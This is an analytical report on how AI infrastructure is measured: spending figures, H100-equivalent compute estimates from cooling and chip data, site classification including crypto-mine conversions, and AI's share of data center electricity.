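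Rising prices are one reason to be careful with investment totals, because they can increase spending without increasing what it buys. Amazon raised its 2026 spending forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion and cited the rising cost of memory, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. If memory explains the whole increase, Amazon will pay 10% more for the same equipment. *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Meta also cited more expensive components and data centers when it raised its forecast to $125–145 billion in the spring.

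Alphabet raised its forecast by $15 billion in July for a different reason. *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald's Platformonomics article on the second quarter, reports that Alphabet said it was receiving capacity faster than it had expected. The two companies' increases look alike in a table of forecasts, but only Alphabet's clearly represents more equipment sooner.

Price rises still explain only a small part of the past year's growth. If everything the four companies bought had become 10% more expensive, their spending would have grown by 67% after adjusting for prices, instead of 84%. Epoch finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat over longer periods, so spending on them should grow roughly in line with their power use, though not with the amount of computing they do.

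The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) states that its figures are not adjusted for price changes. Our World in Data's *Monthly spending on data center construction in the United States* (2026) provides a version in constant 2021 dollars, which is better for comparing years. The adjustment uses an approach that the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis adopted in 2025.

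Leasing is a bigger problem for company figures. Meta's future obligations for data center leases rose from $183 billion to $279 billion in the second quarter of 2026, EMARKETER reports. The $96 billion increase was about three times Meta's capital expenditure of $31 billion in the same quarter. The leases run for years, so the two amounts are not directly comparable, but Meta is adding far more capacity than its capital expenditure suggests. If it built less and leased more, its capital expenditure could fall while construction on its behalf continued to rise.

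Companies also differ in when they count leases. Meta includes the principal it repays each quarter on finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases made with a loan. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because of delays in "third party capacity deliveries". This suggests that Microsoft counts some leased capacity when it arrives. One company might therefore count a rented building in its capital expenditure all at once, while another counts it over many years. Neither would count a building rented under an ordinary operating lease.

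The Census series largely avoids this problem because it records construction work regardless of which private company owns the building. Its weakness is that its figures get revised. The Bureau first estimated December 2025 data center spending at an annual rate of $45 billion, as Construction Owners reported. By December 2026, the series showed about $55.5 billion for the start of the year, judging by the increase reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026). Part of the change may come from a large revision that accompanied the May 2026 release and changed seasonally adjusted construction figures back to January 2019, according to Engineering Inc.'s *New Data Signals Shift from Manufacturing to Digital Infrastructure*.

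Mixing first estimates with revised ones can therefore exaggerate growth. The first estimate for April 2026 was $50.7 billion, according to Electrical Marketing's *Data Centers Still Sizzling with a +28.7% April YOY Spending Increase* (2026). October's $105.2 billion is 107% higher. But Peck reports that spending had risen for eleven months in a row by October, so the revised April figure must be above the $55.5 billion at the start of the year, which puts growth from April to October below 90%. October's figure is itself preliminary, and the Bureau says that a trend in a single category can take as long as eight months to establish. October's 8% jump is therefore not enough to establish a trend by itself, though the eleven-month rise is.

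## The case for counting chips and computing power

Newer AI chips do more computing than older ones for the same electricity, and cost about the same per watt. A building filled with this year's chips can therefore have far more computing power than one filled with last year's, even if both buildings cost the same and use the same amount of electricity. People who want to know how capable AI systems could become, or how many users they could serve, prefer to count computing power directly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of the AI accelerators sold by the largest designers, is based on the reasoning that the stock of chips is a key factor in how much research the field can do and how many models it can train and run.

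A total based on chip sales avoids most of the trouble with the term "data center" because, like an electricity estimate based on equipment, it doesn't require a list of buildings. It also leaves out servers that only handle email or bank records, which national electricity totals include. But a count of chips needs a common unit, because one chip can be several times as fast as another.

### The H100-equivalent

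Epoch's unit is the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak computing speed of one H100:

H100e = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip ÷ 1,979 trillion

The divisor is the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheet gives double that speed, but only for calculations that use sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros. Epoch AI halves Nvidia's figure because, as far as it knows, most leading training runs don't use the shortcut.

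A chip can store each number in a model with 16 bits, 8 bits or sometimes 4. Using fewer bits makes each number less exact, but halving them usually doubles the number of operations per second, so a fair comparison has to use the same number of bits for every chip. Epoch chose 8 because it understands that the major AI developers now train with 8-bit numbers and that 8-bit formats are also common for running models.

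| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | Nvidia | About 2.5 |
| TPU v7 | Google | About 2.3 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | About 0.76 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | About 0.66 |

A million TPU v7 chips therefore count as 2.3 million H100e, and a million Trainium2 chips as 660,000.

Even "chip" can be ambiguous. In late 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave a total of 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped outside China. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) points out that Huang was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each GPU separately, so the usual count would be 3 million. Nvidia also sells a "superchip", the GB200, that contains two B200 GPUs.

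SpaceX's stock market filing describes the first cluster at Colossus 2 as about 110,000 "GB200 processors" with 210 MW of compute power. That is 1.9 kW per processor, close to the 2 kW per GPU in Van Nieuwerburgh's rack, so a "processor" here is almost certainly one GPU. Epoch AI reads the filing that way and counts the cluster as 278,000 H100e. If each processor were instead a superchip with two GPUs, the cluster would hold 220,000 GPUs and the estimate would double.

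### From cooling towers to chips

Nobody has published a chip count for most sites, so Epoch AI estimates one from what is visible outside the building. Its researchers first have to find the site. For example, they read in the news that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, searched satellite images of the area for freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like Amazon's in Indiana. Large cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

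The researchers then study the cooling equipment. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the amount of heat a building can shed gives a good idea of how much power its computers can draw. The researchers identify the type of equipment, count the units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter. They convert these measurements into megawatts of cooling using a statistical model that Epoch built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

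One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. A permit provides an independent check, because it lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons per minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

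The two figures differ by less than 1%. Neither is the building's IT capacity, though, because the towers also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch allows for this with a "cooling overhead":

IT capacity = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead lies between 1 and the site's peak PUE. Epoch's default peak PUE for Google is 1.2, so the computers in the Omaha building could draw between 175 and 210 MW.

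Epoch then works out which chips use that power. If the company hasn't disclosed them, Epoch infers them from who owns the chips and when the building opened, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft building running by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia B200s, and that a Google building that opened in early 2026 contains a mix of TPU v6e and v7. Epoch divides the IT capacity by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other IT equipment, to get the number of chips. It then multiplies that number by the chip's speed to get the computing power.

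According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its estimates, Stargate Abilene, for example, gained 206 MW of IT capacity on November 1, 2026, along with 100,800 B300 chips, or 255,000 H100e. That is about 2.04 kW per chip, so another 100 MW of the same equipment would include about 49,000 chips, or 124,000 H100e.

The evidence for Abilene's power is also unusually good, because Crusoe, which is developing the campus, has published its power and number of GPUs. Epoch AI compared direct reports like these with its own cooling and chip models before choosing 147 MW per building from its six estimates. If it had chosen the highest, 190 MW, the same method would have produced a 29% higher estimate of each building's computing power.

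### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch's margin of error for IT capacity, a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, looks reasonable for its cooling model. In the two cases where Epoch learned a site's real cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where Epoch had another figure to compare, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. These comparisons slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch had tuned it using the same reference data. Product specifications suggest that the same equipment could provide from half to twice the cooling the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, although Epoch hasn't seen errors that large in practice.

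An early analysis of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin produced an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The researchers had used their model for evaporative cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating water, and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. They caught the error because the estimate was so unrealistic, and might have missed it if the estimate had been only 50% too high.

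The cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious fans outside. Amazon uses these buildings at New Carlisle, one of the largest AI sites in the world. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* bases its estimates for the campus on regulatory filings, third-party reports and satellite images of the roofs. As a rule of thumb, Epoch assumes that a building starts running five months after its roof is complete. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud division said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running at New Carlisle, which fits the seven buildings Epoch had counted as operational.

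Guessing the wrong chips can cause a larger error than misjudging the power. On November 6, Epoch AI changed its estimate for a Huawei data center in Wuhu, China, from 199 to 197 MW. Its estimate of computing power fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, because Epoch replaced most of the Ascend 910C chips in its estimate with other models, including 83,600 of Nvidia's H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market. A week earlier, Epoch had guessed that Meta would own the chips at a planned site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and changed the expected chips to match. Projected computing power fell by 39%, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e, but Epoch logged no change in projected power.

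### Computing power per megawatt

Dividing Epoch's estimates of computing power by its estimates of IT capacity shows how much the choice of chip matters. The figures for the first four sites in this table are from late October or November 2026, and those for Huawei's Horinger site cover the buildings that have been running since August.

| Site | IT capacity (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW | Main chips |
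|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | 210 | 293,000 | 1,395 | Google TPU v7 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 | Nvidia, mostly B300 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 | Amazon Trainium2 |
| Horinger, China | 170 | 81,000 | 476 | Huawei Ascend 910C |

New Carlisle has 26% more IT capacity than Abilene, measured in megawatts, but 20% less computing power, measured in H100 equivalents. Each Trainium2 chip at New Carlisle accounts for roughly 0.9 kW, less than half as much as a B300 at Abilene, but the B300 is nearly four times as fast.

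The ratio varies even within New Carlisle. The first sixteen buildings have 754 H100e per megawatt. The two that Epoch added in October have about 1,040, almost the same as the planned buildings that Epoch expects to hold Amazon's newer Trainium3 chips. Epoch seems to have assumed that these two also use Trainium3, although its entry for the site lists only Trainium2. If they had the same ratio as the first sixteen, the whole campus would have about 782,000 H100e, 4% less.

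These ratios mostly reflect the chips at each site, because Epoch often calculates a site's computing power from its megawatts and the chips' specifications. The 4% difference between Abilene and Colossus 2 is very weak evidence about which company runs its site better. The ratios are useful mainly for showing that a single multiplier can't reliably convert total gigawatts to computing power. The 99 sites that Epoch covers have 15.7 GW of IT capacity, which would be 12 million H100e at New Carlisle's ratio and 19 million at Abilene's.

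### What peak speed leaves out

Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy because it relies on specifications, and real performance can be quite different. One reason is that a chip sits idle when data arrives too slowly from memory. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a specification page from a chip research firm, puts the H100's memory bandwidth at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. To reach its peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, the chip must therefore do about 590 operations for every byte it fetches.

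Training can often keep a chip busy with calculations, but a chatbot answering one person cannot. To produce each new piece of text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and with 8-bit numbers it does only about two operations per byte, so it runs at less than 1% of its peak speed. Operators get around this by answering many people at once, so that the chip uses each parameter many times after reading it. Even so, a chip with more or faster memory can be much better at running models than another chip with the same H100e figure. Nvidia's H200 counts about the same as an H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80.

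The comparison between countries also depends on whether one counts memory or computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. It expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplying the two suggests that Nvidia's lead in total computing power, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), will only halve, from roughly 200-fold to 100-fold.

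Comparing chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers favors the H100 in some work. Developers increasingly run models in 4-bit formats, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips have special circuits for these, while the H100 doesn't. If a B200 doubles its speed at 4 bits and an H100 can't, the B200 does the work of about five H100s instead of 2.5. Epoch replies that the number of bits used for the comparison makes little difference in most cases, because most chips speed up by the same proportion when they use fewer bits. That is true of the H100 between 16 and 8 bits, but not below 8.

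A site's chip total also doesn't show whether the chips can work together. Epoch's definition doesn't require the buildings of one data center to share a network, and several companies can share one site. A million H100e in one connected cluster can train a single large model, while the same number in separate clusters may be better suited to serving customers or running many smaller jobs.

Even busy chips do less work than their peak speed allows. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Benchmark Results*, from the AI chip rental company CoreWeave, describes 35% to 45% of peak speed as common in training. An operator at 45% gets 29% more work from the same H100e than one at 35%. Software accounts for some of the differences between brands. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) spent five months testing AMD's MI300X, which should have beaten Nvidia's H100 according to its specifications. Their report, *MI300X vs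 H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, found that the specifications didn't represent the chip's performance in practice. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, so H100e figures for those chips probably overstate what developers get from them.

Epoch AI defends its measure by arguing that AI chips exist to perform operations, so operations per second is the most useful single figure. This argument is good for comparing sites with similar chips, such as Abilene and Colossus 2, because their memory and software are much the same. It is weaker for comparing chips of different brands. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total in H100-equivalents to have a standard unit, but cautions that a count of operations is incomplete.

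### Checking the sites against chip sales

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its list of sites covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The world total could therefore be from 1.3 to 3.3 times the total for the known sites. Epoch searches mostly in the United States and gives priority to large data centers, so many smaller ones are missing.

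Coverage has also risen quickly. Liang (2026), in the trade newspaper DigiTimes, reported that Epoch's sites accounted for about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing in July. If both percentages are right, better coverage alone raised the total for known sites by 70% in about five months. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that worldwide capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would be about 65% in five months. Together, the two would have raised the total for known sites 2.8-fold, with more than half of the increase coming from better coverage.

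The coverage estimate comes from comparing the sites with Epoch's separate estimate of chip sales. You and colleagues estimate Nvidia's sales by dividing revenue by average price, as other analysts of chip shipments do, but they do this separately for each chip model. They split the revenue among models using executives' comments to investors. For Google's chips, they estimate what Google pays Broadcom, which helps design and supply the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* announced a total of more than 15 million H100e for all the designers it covered.

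Figures disclosed by Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, provide a check on the model. Through October 2025, the model estimated 4.3 million H100 and H200 chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, while Huang reported 4 million and 3 million. The model's chip total is only 2% below Huang's, because its overestimate of H100 and H200 chips largely offsets its underestimate of Blackwell chips. Its estimate of computing power is about 7% too low, because each missing Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100 equivalents.

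A wrong guess about the mix of chip models can change an estimate of computing power much more than an estimate of the number of chips. In January 2026, You and colleagues revised their estimates for Google after experts told them that its factories switch to new chips faster than they had assumed. Their estimate of the number of chips rose by 5%, and their estimate of computing power rose by 36%. In most of Epoch's 90% confidence intervals for sales, the upper end is about twice the lower end.

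Estimates of chip sales are a useful check on estimates of data center sites only when the two have separate sources, which isn't the case for Amazon. You et al. estimated that Amazon had deployed 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, mainly because Epoch AI's data showed about 1.3 million at two large campuses, New Carlisle and one in Mississippi. Using that sales estimate to confirm the size of New Carlisle would therefore be circular. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of its data on chip owners when it estimates sites.

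Some of the difference between chip sales and the chips at known sites may also be chips that aren't running. Epoch AI tries to count chips once a designer has delivered them, and they may then sit in boxes until a building is ready. It also doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, though these make little difference while the total is growing so fast.

Neither total shows who uses the chips. SpaceX owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic also uses the site, and the terms of such deals are often secret. Epoch AI keeps separate estimates for users, described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), because a list of owners would give a poor idea of how much computing power companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have.

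Chip sales are the better guide to growth because they don't depend on how many sites researchers have found. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. Emberson's 3.3-fold rate is for the total computing power of all available chips, and its average includes the surge. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate.

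### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared it with Colossus 2, then the largest in the world by computing power. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because its roofs have too little cooling for modern AI servers. They found four finished buildings with dense cooling in the other two zones and used a model to estimate their IT capacity at 286 MW.

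Satellite images also helped them judge which buildings were running. In one image, fans on the cooling towers had colored "ghosts", which appear when the blades are moving. In another, water vapor hung over a tower. They concluded that three of the four buildings were in use. They put the total at 81,000 H100e, from about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share of Colossus 2 |
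|---|---|---|---|
| AI buildings in operation | 3 | 2 | 150% |
| IT capacity | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| Computing power | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | 7% |

Colossus 2 had 5.6 times the IT capacity of Horinger and 2.5 times as much computing power per megawatt, giving it almost 14 times as much computing power in total. The 90% confidence interval for Horinger is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, but that is still only 3% to 13% of the estimate for Colossus 2.

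Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district. Epoch's general formulas include no such discount. The entry therefore gives 216 MW for all four buildings once the last one opens, rather than the 286 MW estimated from their cooling. As a result, the Horinger figure covers only racks in use, while the figures for American sites cover everything the buildings could support. Without the discount, Horinger would have about 107,000 H100e, or 10% of Colossus 2.

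Chip sales make the estimate plausible. Cottier and Bye allowed four months between sale and use, so chips running in August had to come from the 907,000 Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March. Horinger would have needed about 11% of them, a believable share for one of Huawei's largest sites. An estimate of 800,000 chips would have suggested an error. The check depends on the accuracy of the sales figures, though, and outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 Ascend chips to SemiAnalysis's roughly 800,000.

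The 7% figure was out of date by late November, because Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e. That put Horinger at 5.5% of Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch expects Horinger's fourth building to start running in late December and bring the campus to 104,000 H100e, or 7% of the November estimate for Colossus 2.

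## Which facilities count as AI infrastructure

Cottier and Bye had to decide which of Horinger's buildings to count before they could compare it with Colossus 2. Anyone who measures AI infrastructure has to make choices like this, and the main sources make them differently. Epoch AI decides which sites are AI data centers, Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab decide which servers are AI servers, and Cleanview doesn't use an AI label.

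### Labeling sites or servers

Epoch AI defines an AI data center as a site that runs hardware specialized for AI, whether for experiments, training or serving users. This definition suits a group that wants to measure how much AI computing exists, because large AI models need specialized chips. Epoch AI mostly limits its list to sites that started operating in 2024 or later, to focus on facilities designed for AI.

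The date limit could exclude many AI chips, because companies were already buying H100s and older AI chips in 2023 and probably put many of them in buildings that had opened before the cutoff. Small sites are another gap, since Epoch AI thinks the many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing. It accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make its coverage more balanced. The hardware rule could include too much, because it sets no minimum share of AI chips. A building full of ordinary servers could qualify because of a few GPU racks.

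Cleanview says it doesn't label campuses as AI or cloud because most new ones can serve both. The permits and utility filings it uses usually describe a building and its power supply, not what the servers will compute. Omitting the label avoids a guess that could be wrong or soon out of date, but readers may then mistake the total for a measure of AI infrastructure. Cleanview's total of 1,571 operating buildings includes ordinary cloud halls, companies' own data centers and cryptocurrency mines, so it overstates AI infrastructure by an unknown amount.

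Smith and colleagues classify servers because two servers in the same room can draw very different amounts of power. Most of the servers they count as AI servers contain GPUs or custom AI chips. They also include some that have only conventional processors but much more memory and networking than usual, which the market research firm Omdia counts as AI servers. This approach cannot show where AI computing takes place. It also classifies servers by design rather than use, so it would include a GPU server that renders film graphics and exclude an ordinary server that prepares training data.

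### Training, inference and conventional sites

Bashir and colleagues' comparison of conventional and AI data centers suggests that size or load pattern might identify an AI site from outside.

| | Conventional | AI inference | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers per site | Tens of thousands | Tens of thousands | Hundreds of thousands to millions |
| Number of sites | Hundreds | Hundreds | A few dozen |
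| Power demand | Up to 100 MW | Hundreds of MW | Hundreds of MW to 10 GW |
| Load pattern | Smooth, follows users' day | Smooth, follows users' day | Starts on schedule, then swings sharply |

Size is a less reliable sign of AI use than the table suggests. Some of the AI sites that Epoch AI covers are under 50 MW, which is within the conventional range, and a cryptocurrency mine can draw hundreds of megawatts without running any AI.

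The load pattern is more informative, but it doesn't cleanly separate training from inference. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, analyzed GPU power measurements from a public dataset of generative AI jobs. Power varied mostly over seconds in training and in offline inference, which processes requests in batches with no user waiting. In online inference, where users expect an immediate answer, it varied mostly over tens of seconds or longer. A site that runs offline inference could therefore look like a training site. Xie and colleagues caution that these patterns may not hold for all AI work.

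Outsiders would also struggle to see the patterns. Bashir and colleagues point out that the standard electricity meter records cumulative use at long intervals, so its readings don't show swings that last a few seconds. Batteries on the site can also smooth some of these swings before they reach the grid.

A site can also move from one column of the table to another without any construction. The same GPUs can train a model one month and answer users' questions the next. An engineer told Smith and colleagues that training servers may later move to secondary clusters, which would extend their working lives. Inference also makes up a growing share of the work. Smith and colleagues assume that training used about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will use about 20% in 2030, so many sites now called training sites could be doing mostly inference by then.

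Owners can also convert conventional halls to AI use. Smith and colleagues assume that ordinary servers last 5.7 years, after which the owner of a cloud hall can replace them with GPU servers if the power and cooling allow it. Under Epoch's definition, the building becomes an AI data center when the new hardware starts running. A permit database would not show the change unless the owner also needed new generators or cooling equipment.

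### Shared buildings and plain ones

Colocation buildings are hard to classify because AI may occupy only part of them. Suppose a building has 20 MW of IT capacity and one tenant uses 5 MW for GPUs, while a bank and a hospital use the rest. The whole building could meet Epoch's definition, since one landlord operates it. If researchers estimated its power from the cooling equipment and didn't know about the other tenants, they would attribute all 20 MW to AI. At about 2 kW per GPU, they would estimate 10,000 GPUs when the building has 2,500.

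Epoch is more likely to leave out a building of this size and miss the 2,500 GPUs. Berkeley Lab's model would include the GPUs in the national total, because they appear in shipment data, but could not show which building they were in. Cleanview would count the building as one data center and include its full capacity.

The same uncertainty affects some of the largest sites. QTS, a company that leases data centers to others, has a campus in Henrico County, Virginia, with 921 MW of operating capacity. Cleanview ranks it third in the country. At a peak PUE of 1.4, Epoch AI's default for such companies, the campus would have about 658 MW of IT capacity. The fifth-largest site on Epoch's list has 636 MW, so the campus would rank in the top five if all of it ran AI, but it isn't on the list. Perhaps only part of the campus runs AI, or Epoch hasn't covered it, or one of the capacity figures is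 wrong. A list of the tenants and the power each one uses for AI chips would be much more useful for settling the question than another satellite image.

Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, so they can hold AI chips with no visible sign of them. At about 0.9 kW per Trainium2 chip, as in Epoch's estimates for New Carlisle, 50,000 chips would need about 45 MW, an ordinary amount for a cloud building. New Carlisle is easy to classify only because Amazon has said what is there. If Amazon put the same chips in a few of its older Northern Virginia buildings, an observer judging by size and visible cooling would take those buildings for ordinary cloud facilities.

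Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as AI hardware packs more power into each rack. New AI buildings should then be easier to recognize, but the ones Amazon has already built will remain hard to identify.

### Cryptocurrency mines and conversions

Cryptocurrency mines and AI sites need similar grid connections, and both concentrate a lot of power in a small area. Xie and colleagues put the Stargate campus in Abilene at about 700 MW per square mile and Riot Platforms' mine in Corsicana, Texas, at about 1,000. They find larger differences in the economics. How much a mine runs depends largely on coin prices and fixed rules, and its owner can switch it off when electricity is expensive. Demand for AI is harder to predict, and a cloud company can't easily switch off machines that its customers have rented.

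Grid planners therefore have good reason to count cryptocurrency mines, which people measuring AI can reasonably exclude. But mining companies are now converting their sites to AI, so a site's category can change.

IREN's site in Childress, Texas, was at the top of Cleanview's list of operating data centers in June 2026, which showed it with 750 MW of capacity and as having opened in 2023. Very little of that capacity was used for AI a year earlier. In its results for the year to June 2025, IREN reported 810 MW of operating capacity across all its sites, but only 1,900 Nvidia GPUs. At 2 kW each, those GPUs would need about 4 MW, or 0.5% of IREN's operating capacity.

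The conversion at Childress involves both new buildings and existing ones. In August 2026, two months after Cleanview's June list, IREN delivered the first of four 50 MW liquid-cooled deployments to Microsoft, which are in new buildings (IREN, 2026). In May, IREN announced a $3.4 billion contract to provide Nvidia with computing from air-cooled GPUs, which it will install within 60 MW of existing data centers at Childress from early 2027 (IREN, 2026). Those 60 MW will change category without a new building. The two contracts cover 260 MW, about a third of the site's 750 MW, although the Microsoft figure leaves out cooling and the site total includes it.

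Bitcoin mining machines can't run AI models, so IREN has to remove them when it converts a mine into an AI data center. It wrote off $639 million in the year to June 2026, mostly on mining hardware at sites it was converting. GPUs also need more reliable power than mining machines, and IREN planned to add backup generators and batteries for all the GPUs at its sites in British Columbia. The land, the grid connection and some of the buildings can be reused.

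Conversion also leaves some capacity temporarily unused for either mining or AI. IREN said its revenue fell in the first quarter of 2026 partly because it had removed mining machines before the replacement GPUs were installed and earning money. A database that listed an empty hall from that period as an operating mine or an AI data center would be wrong in either case.

Revenue is an especially misleading measure of how far a company has converted from mining to AI, because AI earns far more per megawatt. AI cloud services brought in $200 million of IREN's $228 million in revenue in the quarter to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *IREN Targets More Than $4 Billion in ARR by Jan. 31, 2027* (2026). That is 88%, up from 23% two quarters earlier. IREN expects Microsoft to pay an average of $1.9 billion a year for 200 MW of IT capacity. At that rate, $200 million a quarter corresponds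 to only about 84 MW, roughly a tenth of the 810 MW that IREN had in operation in mid-2025.

Including cryptocurrency mines noticeably raises national totals in megawatts. Cleanview's June list included three large sites owned by companies known for mining: IREN (750 MW), Riot (700 MW) and Core Scientific (391 MW, in Denton, Texas). Together they made up 0.4% of the 751 operating sites but 5.9% of the 31,255 MW of operating capacity. Mining's full share could be higher, because this count leaves out smaller mines, or lower, if parts of these three sites had already switched to AI.

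If the three sites ran at full power all year, they would use about 16 TWh. Including them would raise Smith and colleagues' national estimate for 2024, which is 192 TWh without mining, by 8%. Mines use less than their maximum, so 16 TWh is an upper limit for the three sites.

The effect on growth rates may matter more. If Cleanview left out all three sites in June and added them after they converted to AI, its total would rise by 6.3% even if the sites drew no more power from the grid. If it counted them throughout, the total would stay the same and hide the increase in AI capacity. Listing conversions separately from new construction would avoid both problems.

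### AI's share of data center electricity

Berkeley Lab's projection for 2030 shows how much AI's share depends on the measure used. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 84% of server electricity but 55% of all data center electricity, which also covers storage, networks, cooling and electrical losses. They expect AI servers to make up nearly 40% of all servers by number.

The report's other figures suggest that AI servers used roughly 40 TWh in 2024. Of the 132 TWh that reached computing equipment that year, networks used about 9 TWh. The 26.7 million servers without accelerators would have used about 61 TWh if each consumed as much as the report's projection implies for 2030. If storage took another 20 TWh or so, the remainder would average 1.1 kW for each of the 4.2 million servers with accelerators. This is plausible, since the report gives an average of 0.95 kW for those with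 custom chips.

| What is divided by what | 2024, rough estimate | 2030, projected |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI servers ÷ number of all servers | 14% | Nearly 40% |
| Electricity used by AI servers ÷ electricity used by all servers | 40% | 84% |
| Electricity used by AI servers ÷ electricity used by all computing equipment | 30% | 75% |
| Electricity used by AI servers ÷ all data center electricity | 21% | 55% |
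| Electricity used by AI servers and their cooling ÷ all data center electricity | 24% | 62% |

A 10% error in the figure for conventional servers would change the 21% by about three percentage points. By the same calculation, AI servers use about 30% of all data center electricity in 2025 and 38% in 2026, assuming the average PUE falls steadily until 2030. These shares depend on the report's projections as well as past data.

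In Smith and colleagues' alternative scenarios for 2030, AI servers' share of all data center electricity ranges from 53% to 59%. This narrow range understates the uncertainty. AI servers' electricity is part of both the numerator and the denominator, so a large change in AI use moves the share only a little. Total data center electricity use is 578 TWh at the low end of the range and 782 TWh at the high end. The scenarios also hold electricity use by conventional servers fixed, although that figure could also be wrong.

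A calculation based on sites gives a much wider range. Epoch AI's 99 sites have 20.4 GW of facility capacity and typically use 60% to 80% of it on average, or 107 to 143 TWh a year. Bashir and colleagues cite an IEA projection that global data center electricity use will grow from 415 TWh in 2024 to about 945 TWh in 2030. At a constant growth rate, it would be roughly 545 TWh in 2026. Epoch's sites alone would account for 20% to 26% of that.

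Those sites hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power. If the rest uses electricity at the same rate, AI's share worldwide rises to between 43% and 57%. The comparable US figure for 2026, including cooling for AI servers, is about 43%. But Epoch's coverage could be anywhere from 30% to 79%, which widens the world range to between 25% and 87%, so the two estimates agree less closely than they appear to. The missing sites may also use more electricity than their computing power implies, because older chips do less computing per watt. The IEA's projection may also be too low, and a larger world total would make AI's share smaller. Smith and colleagues note that the IEA projects about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030, compared with their own 649 TWh.

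A better inventory of AI chips in small and older buildings would be the most useful new evidence for the world estimate. Uncertainty about coverage alone changes the result by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.3 for the assumption about average use.

For the US estimate, measurements from commercial inference servers would help most. Smith and colleagues' figure for idle power comes from tests at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and companies may run their machines differently. Raising both idle power and utilization to 30% for inference servers increases the average power of AI servers in 2030 by about 28%. A few months of power readings from commercial data halls would show which assumptions are more accurate, especially if operators also recorded which servers were training models and which were answering users.

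## When a planned data center should count

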